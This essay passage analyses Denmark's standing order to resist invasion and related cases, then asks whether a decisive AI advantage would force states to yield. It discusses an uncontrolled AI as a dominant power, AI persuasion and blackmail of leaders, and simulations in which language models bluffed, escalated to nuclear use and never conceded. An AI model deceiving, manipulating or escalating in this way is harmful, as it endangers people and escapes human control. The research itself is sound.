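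Norway's directive of June 1949, which Norwegians call "the poster on the wall", tells officers to resist an armed attack even if they have no orders. The Elverum authorisation had already set a precedent for keeping lawful authority out of enemy hands by letting the cabinet act for the country wherever it was. The directive covers what a local commander should do when he can't reach the cabinet.

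Sweden put its rule in a brochure for the public. The Local's *Sweden releases updated booklet of war precautions in English* (2018) quotes the key sentence as "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." The government sent that edition to 4.8 million households. The brochure goes back to the Second World War, and the Estonian institute ICDS (2018) called the sentence "vintage Cold War discourse". According to International Business Times, a later edition moved the warning from the middle of the brochure to one of the first pages. It now says that Sweden will never surrender if another country attacks it and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false". The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency still offers the brochure.

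A brochure has no legal force of its own, and a Swedish government could still decide to stop fighting. But the government would then have to persuade people to believe an announcement it had told them in advance would be false. The warning is most useful against false messages like the German leaflets over Copenhagen and Quisling's radio broadcast, because people who expect such messages are less likely to act on them.

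The Baltic states have used other means to show that they are ready to fight. Telley reports that Estonia has recruited tens of thousands of people into its civil defence corps and that Lithuanians teach weekend courses in guerrilla warfare. He quotes the commander of Estonia's special forces, Colonel Riho Ühtegi, as saying that the Russians could reach Tallinn in two days but would die there, "and they know this". Preparations like these increase the harm that defenders could do to an invader, whereas the Danish order mainly makes it more likely that they will fight.

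### Would the order have changed 9 April 1940?

The order takes effect only when an attack begins, so it would not have helped Denmark before the invasion. The government could still have refused to mobilise on 8 April, and the army would have been just as small.

Such a rule would have made more difference at dawn, because it would have ruled out the navy's instruction to hold fire. But few ships were near Copenhagen, and the warning gun at Middelgrund was not working, which no rule could have fixed.

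The ceasefire is harder to judge. The king and his ministers were under great pressure when they met at the palace, but they were not prisoners, so on Engell's reading the army would have had to obey them. Commanders would first have had to check that the order was genuine, which might have taken minutes near the capital and hours in Jutland. General Prior, who wanted to fight on, could also have argued that a cabinet with German troops outside and bombers overhead was already "out of action". The text does not define that phrase, so its effect might have depended on how willing the general was to fight.

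Germany would probably have invaded anyway, because it wanted the airfield at Aalborg and had little to fear from the Danish army. If Germany had known about the order and believed it, it might have changed its plan by sending more troops or bombing sooner, since landing about 800 men in the capital made most sense if leaders there could end the whole war. The order would probably have led to another day or so of fighting, more Danish deaths and the same occupation. The government could have used the extra time to escape, but only if it had already made plans to leave.

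The Danish rule fits Hácha's case better. He gave his order at night from the enemy's capital, and Czech officers under such a rule would have had good grounds to ignore it. But the ministers in Prague, who had already stopped the army's preparations, were still free and could have issued a valid order themselves. Even in his case, the rule would have prevented capitulation only if someone in authority had wanted to fight.

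### The attempt to repeal the order

The 1986 motion came from members of two left-wing parties, the Left Socialists and the Socialist People's Party. They wanted political authorities to decide whether Danish units would fight, and parliament to approve any real war. Until then, units would withdraw where they could and fight only to defend themselves.

Their main objection was that Denmark could not defend itself against a determined great power, whatever one thought of 9 April. They called an order that automatically took the country into such a war "suicidal" and said it would cause unimaginable destruction even without nuclear weapons. Engell replied that Denmark no longer stood alone, because it belonged to NATO and an attack on it would bring in the other members. He also thought the order made war less likely by warning every hostile power that Danish forces would fight even if an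 attack surprised them or cut their communications.

The alliance is the stronger part of his reply, because holding out for a day is worth much more if allied troops are on their way. It had little value in 1940, when Britain had said it would not come. His claim about deterrence is plausible but harder to check, and it doesn't address the deaths that would follow if deterrence failed.

The supporters of repeal also feared that the order would turn a small incident into a war. Albrechtsen and colleagues pointed out that it requires commanders to switch from defence to attack as soon as they can, which could be disastrous after a confused clash in the Baltic. Thoft, one of the sponsors, said in the debate that a threat has to be partly automatic to be believable, but the more automatic it is, the more easily politicians can lose control of it. He cited an American congressional report that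 had counted 3,734 errors in the United States' warning system.

Houe, a Conservative, answered that waiting for a vote could amount to capitulating in advance, because an enemy might capture or kill the ministers and members of parliament first. He added that parliament had once been unable to meet in peacetime, only about a year and a half earlier. His argument is a good reason to let units defend themselves without a vote, which the motion also allowed, but a weaker reason to tell them to counter-attack.

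A lawful government may also need to stop a war it has lost. Engell answered that it can, but Thoft doubted that soldiers would recognize a genuine order to stop. He exaggerated slightly when he said the standing order demanded complete certainty, since it requires only as much as is necessary. Still, a unit with no working radio link could go on killing and dying after the government had agreed to a ceasefire.

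The Dutch government avoided this problem in May 1940 by leaving General Winkelman behind to decide when to stop fighting. A state can arrange this in advance by naming who may order a ceasefire and how that person will prove their authority. Sweden's public warning makes no exception for such an order, so Sweden would find it harder to stop fighting if it chose to.

The government and the main parties rejected repeal. The spokesman for the Social Democrats, the party that had led the government in 1940, dismissed the proposals as puffed-up student nit-picking.

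### Greenland, 2026

The order is still in force. In November 2025 Schack complained that it refers to documents and procedures that no longer apply, and that the rules on defending the country assume a clear line between war and peace. He wrote that Danish politicians should at least know that someone decided more than 70 years ago that the forces would fight on under threat of reprisals.

Two months later, newspapers around the world reported the order. President Donald Trump had repeatedly threatened to take Greenland, an autonomous Danish territory, by force if necessary. When the Danish newspaper Berlingske asked about the 1952 rule, the defence ministry said it "remains in force", in LBC's translation. Brezar reported in *Danish soldiers would shoot back if invaded, government confirms* (2026) that the order would also apply to American troops trying to seize the island. Prime Minister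 Mette Frederiksen said that if the United States attacked another NATO country, "everything stops", including NATO.

Some newspapers reported that Denmark had issued a new order aimed at the United States. Newser, citing the fact-checking site Snopes, corrected these reports, explaining that the ministry had only confirmed an old rule that names no enemy. The publicity still helped the rule work as a commitment, because an order can't influence an attacker who doesn't know about it.

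Engell's defence of the order does not fit Greenland well, because he relied on NATO and the attacker would have been its strongest member, the United States. Danish troops could not have held Greenland against US forces for long, but other European countries could still make an attack riskier. Nasha Niva's *Denmark Declares "Royal Order on the Use of Troops" in Greenland Active* reports that Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden sent reconnaissance units after Denmark invited allies to exercise there, and that the Danish Ministry of Defence announced a larger Danish military presence.

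The order could matter even with very few soldiers on the island. An American president might otherwise have hoped to take Greenland before anyone in Copenhagen decided to shoot. The order meant he had to expect American troops to kill Danes, and perhaps other Europeans, and to lose some of their own. Such deaths in an attack on an ally would do a president serious political damage, though he might still decide to go ahead.

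The commitment has a gap, however. Denmark's military headquarters in Greenland, the Arctic Command, would judge whether a situation counts as an attack, according to Brezar. American forces already have a base in the north-west of the island, so the arrival of more would not necessarily be an invasion. This discretion makes an accidental war less likely, but it also gives an attacker a reason to move in gradually, so that no single step clearly requires a Danish officer to open fire.

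## Would a decisive advantage in AI bring compliance without war?

In April 1940 Germany was far stronger than Norway, but it could not seize London, so Norwegian ministers had some hope of rescue and somewhere to go when that hope failed. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to impose its will on all other actors, would leave its opponents with no hope of rescue and no refuge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) with advanced AI in mind, set the standard at "complete world domination".

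If one state built far better AI than anyone else, other governments might submit to it as Hácha and the Danish ministers submitted to Germany. Some proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) seem to count on this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such plans assume rivals will accept a lasting imbalance, and that China would not wait passively for American orders. No state has a decisive advantage in AI today, so any account of how others would respond to one is speculation. But the cases of 1939 and 1940 can help show which parts of the argument are weak.

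### What would count as decisive

How much superiority a state needs depends on its opponents. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the dominant state might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

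Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps through a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's essential services, or through much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome its rivals' nuclear forces and decide their fate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, but subnuclear dominance would be more than enough to subdue a country like Denmark.

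The advantage might come from a single weapon or from general economic strength. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) imagined a company whose next model could do the work of a million top programmers. He also described the danger of a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to strike back in kind. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues that broad technological change and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

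How long the lead would last also matters. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages, which let the leader pull further ahead. A government that expected the lead to fade would have a reason to hold out.

### The argument in premises

The case for expecting compliance without war can be set out as follows:

1. One state gains an advantage in AI that makes defence against it hopeless.
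2. Other leaders see this advantage and believe in it.
3. They expect the stronger state to spare them if they yield.
4. They can neither retaliate nor wait for help.
5. Their soldiers and officials obey an order to yield.
6. Other states will therefore comply without a war.

Each premise has a counterpart among the factors that separated the five cases.

| Premise | Where it held | Where it failed |
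|---|---|---|
| Defence is hopeless | Czech lands, Denmark, Luxembourg | Finland, whose army held out for 105 days |
| Leaders believe it | Denmark, whose ministers had thought so for years | Finland, whose foreign minister did not expect an attack |
| They expect to keep something by yielding | Denmark | Norway, once Hitler insisted on Quisling |
| No retaliation and no help | Czech lands, Denmark | Norway, which hoped for the British navy |
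| The country obeys | Czech lands, Denmark | Norway, whose ships abroad ignored the politicians in Oslo |

If each of the five premises were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, all five would hold only about one time in three. But a government can yield even when one of them is false, as Hácha did when he signed despite having little reason to trust Hitler.

### Hopeless defence

The claim that small states cannot defend themselves is plausible even without AI. Germany overran Denmark in a few hours in 1940 with the ordinary weapons of the time. A large lead in AI would matter more against countries such as Poland or Japan, whose serious armies could inflict heavy losses on any present attacker.

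James Fearon, whose theory explains why bargains fail and wars start, doubts that even a large lead in AI would quickly leave opponents helpless. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production methods and trained units. Each involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Rivals would be working during this time too, so a lead in the laboratory could shrink before it became a military advantage.

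Fearon expects early users of AI to gain some military advantage. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI might help a state seize territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons. If one side could disable the other's communications and targeting while protecting its own, its army would be much more effective, at least for a while. But he guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them.

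This makes it plausible that many countries would, for a limited time, have no hope of resisting successfully. An attacker would not need longer than that, just as Germany needed its advantage over Denmark for only a morning.

### Seeing the advantage and believing it

A lead in AI might be much harder to detect than the German bombers that Danish ministers could see overhead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders. Governments could then disagree about whether anyone had an advantage, as Russian and Japanese leaders disagreed about their chances in 1904.

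Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A state might therefore win compliance by bluffing, or fail to win it with a real advantage that other leaders doubt.

The worked example shows how sure a government would need to be that a threat is real before complying. Suppose the stronger state demands control of the whole country and fighting cannot preserve independence. With the earlier illustrative values, fighting is then worth −10. If t is the probability that the stronger state can and will carry out its threat, refusing is worth 100(1 − t) − 10t.

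| Chance of a kept promise | Value of yielding | Yielding is better if t is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 78% |

A government that distrusts the stronger state's promise should yield only if it has much better evidence of the threat. The stronger state would have to show what it can do.

Demonstrating an advantage in AI may weaken it, whereas bombers over a city remain effective after everyone has seen them. Many cyberattacks depend on a flaw that the victim does not know about, so a state that uses one to prove its power gives the victim a chance to find and repair the flaw. Japan had the same problem in 1904, because revealing its plan of attack would have given Russia a chance to prepare.

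A good reply to this objection is that a state can reveal one weakness in an opponent's systems and keep others in reserve. If its AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, a demonstration does little to reduce its advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that flaws in power grids and water systems often go unrepaired for years or decades, because operators cannot switch the systems off or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. A victim could know exactly how it was attacked and still be unable to prevent the same attack from happening again.

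But cyberattacks have another limit as tools of coercion. Fearon argues that an attacker could disable a nuclear force's communications only temporarily, so it would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. The same probably holds for a conventional army. A sudden cyberattack is therefore better suited to brute force, as the opening move in an invasion, than to making a government sign an agreement, because an attacker that expects its advantage to last a few days has little reason to spend them negotiating.

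Tests of an AI system's hacking ability can measure whether it breaks into a network, but they don't settle whether a threatened government would surrender. The government would also have to judge how long the damage would last, whether the attacker could do it again, and whether troops would follow.

### Promises from a state nobody can restrain

Cebul and colleagues argued that the more powerful a state is, the harder it is to believe that it will stop after its first demand. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, because other states could not punish the state that held it for breaking a promise to stop. Their only grounds for believing the promise would be what that state wanted, or a record of restraint that it might no longer need.

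The United States had a similar advantage after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons and proposed to put atomic energy under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin realised that Western states could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies on the Security Council, which would have secured American dominance for a generation. He seems to have refused because of what would follow an agreement. The case is only a partial test, because the United States had few bombs at first and did not threaten to use them if he refused.

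A helpless state should yield even to a liar, as Hácha did, so the weakness of promises should matter most to states that still have something to lose by yielding, such as a nuclear force or an army that could hold out for months. A demand to give these up would resemble the demand for the Czech fortifications.

Germany kept its promise to Denmark for three years partly because it needed Danish farmers, officials and police to work willingly. AI could weaken this kind of protection. Hendrycks and colleagues expect large numbers of capable AI agents to rival a skilled workforce, so that a state with enough computer chips would depend less on human labour. If it could run an occupied country with little help from the inhabitants, it would lose less by breaking its promises. They also fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Both ideas are speculative,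 but they suggest that Denmark's experience is a poor guide to how such a state would treat those who yielded.

The dominant actor might also be an AI system that no government controls. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that many of the restraints that keep people from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. Most people, for example, would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A government facing such a system would have no past behavior to help it judge whether the system would keep its promises.

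### Nuclear weapons

None of the five governments could have hurt its attacker badly enough to make victory pointless, but a nuclear state could. Fearon explains that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The United States has far greater forces but has not been able to coerce North Korea into disarming.

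Fearon argues that to escape this, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stocks at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, change its plans at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would face similar problems, and nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles.

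Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that these protections would last. They mention sensors that could reveal submarines, AI that could locate mobile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. They also allow for weapons nobody has yet imagined. Fearon answers that if AGI can have any power consistent with the laws of physics, no policy can protect against it and there is nothing left to discuss.

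Fearon has the stronger argument about coercion. Besides being able to disarm its opponent, the attacker needs enough confidence in an untested operation to risk its own cities, and the opponent has to believe it has that confidence. Fearon thinks no AI calculation could provide such confidence, because there would be no real data to check it against. A leader might still be reckless, or might trust an AI system's confident prediction that the operation would work.

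Fearon's argument applies to fewer countries than it may seem to. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and those that rely on an ally's would have to trust the ally to risk its own cities for them. Fearon also limits his claim to vital interests, since a nuclear state might give up marginal territory rather than risk nuclear war. The most likely targets of AI-backed coercion are therefore states without nuclear weapons that are unsure who would come to their aid, like those that faced Germany in 1940.

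For small states, the kind of advantage would matter a great deal. Under subnuclear dominance, other nuclear powers would still exist and could offer help, supplies or refuge. Under a strategic monopoly, there would be no equivalent of wartime London. Had Germany held such a monopoly, the Norwegian government could not have kept its merchant fleet in the war, and the Luxembourg ministers could not have escaped German rule by leaving. The strongest point in favour of the argument is that a truly decisive advantage would destroy the hope of outside help everywhere at once.

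### Rivals who act first

Denmark and Luxembourg could not have stopped Germany from arming. A great power that saw a rival approaching a strategic monopoly might be able to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage the project. They describe a series of possible steps:

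1. Spying on the project.
2. Secretly damaging its training runs, in which a new AI system learns from data.
3. Openly attacking data centres or their power supply by computer.
4. Attacking the buildings physically.
5. Widening the conflict to other targets.

They think sabotage would be relatively easy, because large data centres are hard to hide and cannot withstand modern missiles. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could interfere during construction. If they are right, the leading state would probably never get as far as issuing an ultimatum.

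Sabotage has the same problem as the ultimatum, however, since rivals must notice the danger in time. If progress is gradual and hard to observe, they may strike too late or attack a project that was no threat. A small state can't take part in this standoff, but it might benefit from it, as Finland did when Stalin feared British and French intervention.

Expecting others to submit could itself make war more likely. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries that each choose between a normal programme and a faster, riskier one. Both tend to choose the faster one when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. In the model, the country that comes second still gets a positive payoff because it adopts the technology later. If coming second meant taking orders from the winner, that payoff could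 be negative, and the pressure to race or to sabotage would be greater.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever leads it, by making its AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's new capabilities. For a smaller country, similar preparation might mean backup communications and emergency services that work without outside networks. This would make its defence less hopeless and give leaders more time before they had to answer a threat.

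### Obedience and the range of answers

Even a leader who wants to yield needs others to cooperate, as the Czech army did when Hácha surrendered. Standing orders like Denmark's could now make officers hesitate to obey a surrender order from a captured government.

Fearon thinks changing what large numbers of people do every day would be difficult for AGI too, because it requires information that they hold privately and agreement among groups with conflicting interests. In occupied Luxembourg, Gustav Simon controlled who could work and still could not get the census answers he wanted. An AI system might produce better propaganda than his, but people would still know who was behind it.

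A state with a decisive advantage in AI might not need a small state's compliance if it could use machines to police the country. That would be brute force, although it might involve little fighting. People who expect a decisive advantage to bring peace sometimes mean only that resistance would be brief.

The five cases also show that governments can respond differently to the same threat, as Denmark and Norway did. A state seeking world domination would have to coerce many governments. If ten governments each had an 80 per cent chance of yielding, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would yield would be about 11 per cent.

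Governments would influence one another's decisions. One country's quick defeat might frighten the rest, as the fall of Poland discouraged the Danes, or harden them if the victor treated that country badly. A few refusals would not save anyone from a state that could defeat everyone, but that state would have to fight, so its advantage would not have brought compliance without war. Compliance by most governments and war against a few seems more plausible than compliance by all.

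### Less time to decide

AI could speed up both an attack and the threat that comes with it. Shorter deadlines would make it harder for leaders to consult parliament, ask allies for help or leave the capital. But a short deadline did not stop Norway's cabinet from refusing Germany's demands in 1940.

Speed can also work against the coercer. Hácha feared that he could not restrain everyone in time, and the garrison at Místek did fight before his order went out. An ultimatum that expired in minutes might leave a willing government no way to comply, so a state that wanted compliance would have to allow enough time for people to respond.

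The best experimental evidence on deadlines concerns AI systems, not human leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 simulated crises, 12 of which had a deadline. Each side announced its intentions, truthfully or not, before both moved at the same time. The models' makers have since superseded all three.

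| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened or began strategic nuclear attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time to the other two models, although it had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, who had learned that it would not use them. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it became far more aggressive, and opponents who had counted on its restraint lost. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. Still, the result suggests that a deadline meant to force a surrender may provoke a desperate attack.

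### Pressure on individual leaders

Hitler tailored his treatment of Hácha to the man himself while Hácha was in Berlin, cut off from his cabinet. AI could let a state study many leaders at once and adjust its arguments, threats and offers to each.

There is good evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers, including some from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion contest, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their subjects, did research, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

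The AI system's advantage seemed to come mostly from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, human experts could match it when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that the greater danger to a government may be a flood of plausible reasons why defence is hopeless, like those Danish ministers came up with themselves, rather than a secret psychological trick.

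The evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a larger 2025 experiment in which personalisation had only small effects.

Persuading people in experiments is very different from coercing a state, because none of the participants were deciding whether to surrender their country. A president has advisers, rivals and public commitments, and has good reason to distrust messages from an enemy. Persuasion would probably work better indirectly, by discouraging the public or convincing officials that their allies would not come. A simple defence is to make sure that nobody can decide alone. King Haakon, for example, refused to answer Bräuer before he had seen his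 ministers.

Blackmail by an AI could be more dangerous than argument. Fearon imagines an AGI that could extort or brainwash a country's leaders, and is not sure what could be done about it. He says nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. The persuasion results do not show that AI can control people in this way.

### Advice from AI systems

Governments may also ask their own AI systems whether to yield. In Payne's simulations, AI models could choose from 30 actions, including eight concessions that ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model ever chose a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their choices.

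Threats rarely worked on the AI models either. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from signals to actual use. Claude gave one reason the Athenians at Melos would have recognized. It wrote that if it backed down, every rival would see "that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed. Every match had a winner, so a player that surrendered lost, whereas the Danish ministers thought they could save lives and keep their institutions by surrendering. The players were also nuclear superpowers of roughly comparable strength, so none was ever in Denmark's position. The results therefore don't show what a model would advise a small country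 facing overwhelming force.

They do give a reason to test such advice before relying on it. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers described it. A cabinet advised by such a model might refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted, and end up in a war it could not win. An error in the model's assessment of the enemy's strength or the chance of rescue could just as easily lead the cabinet to surrender.
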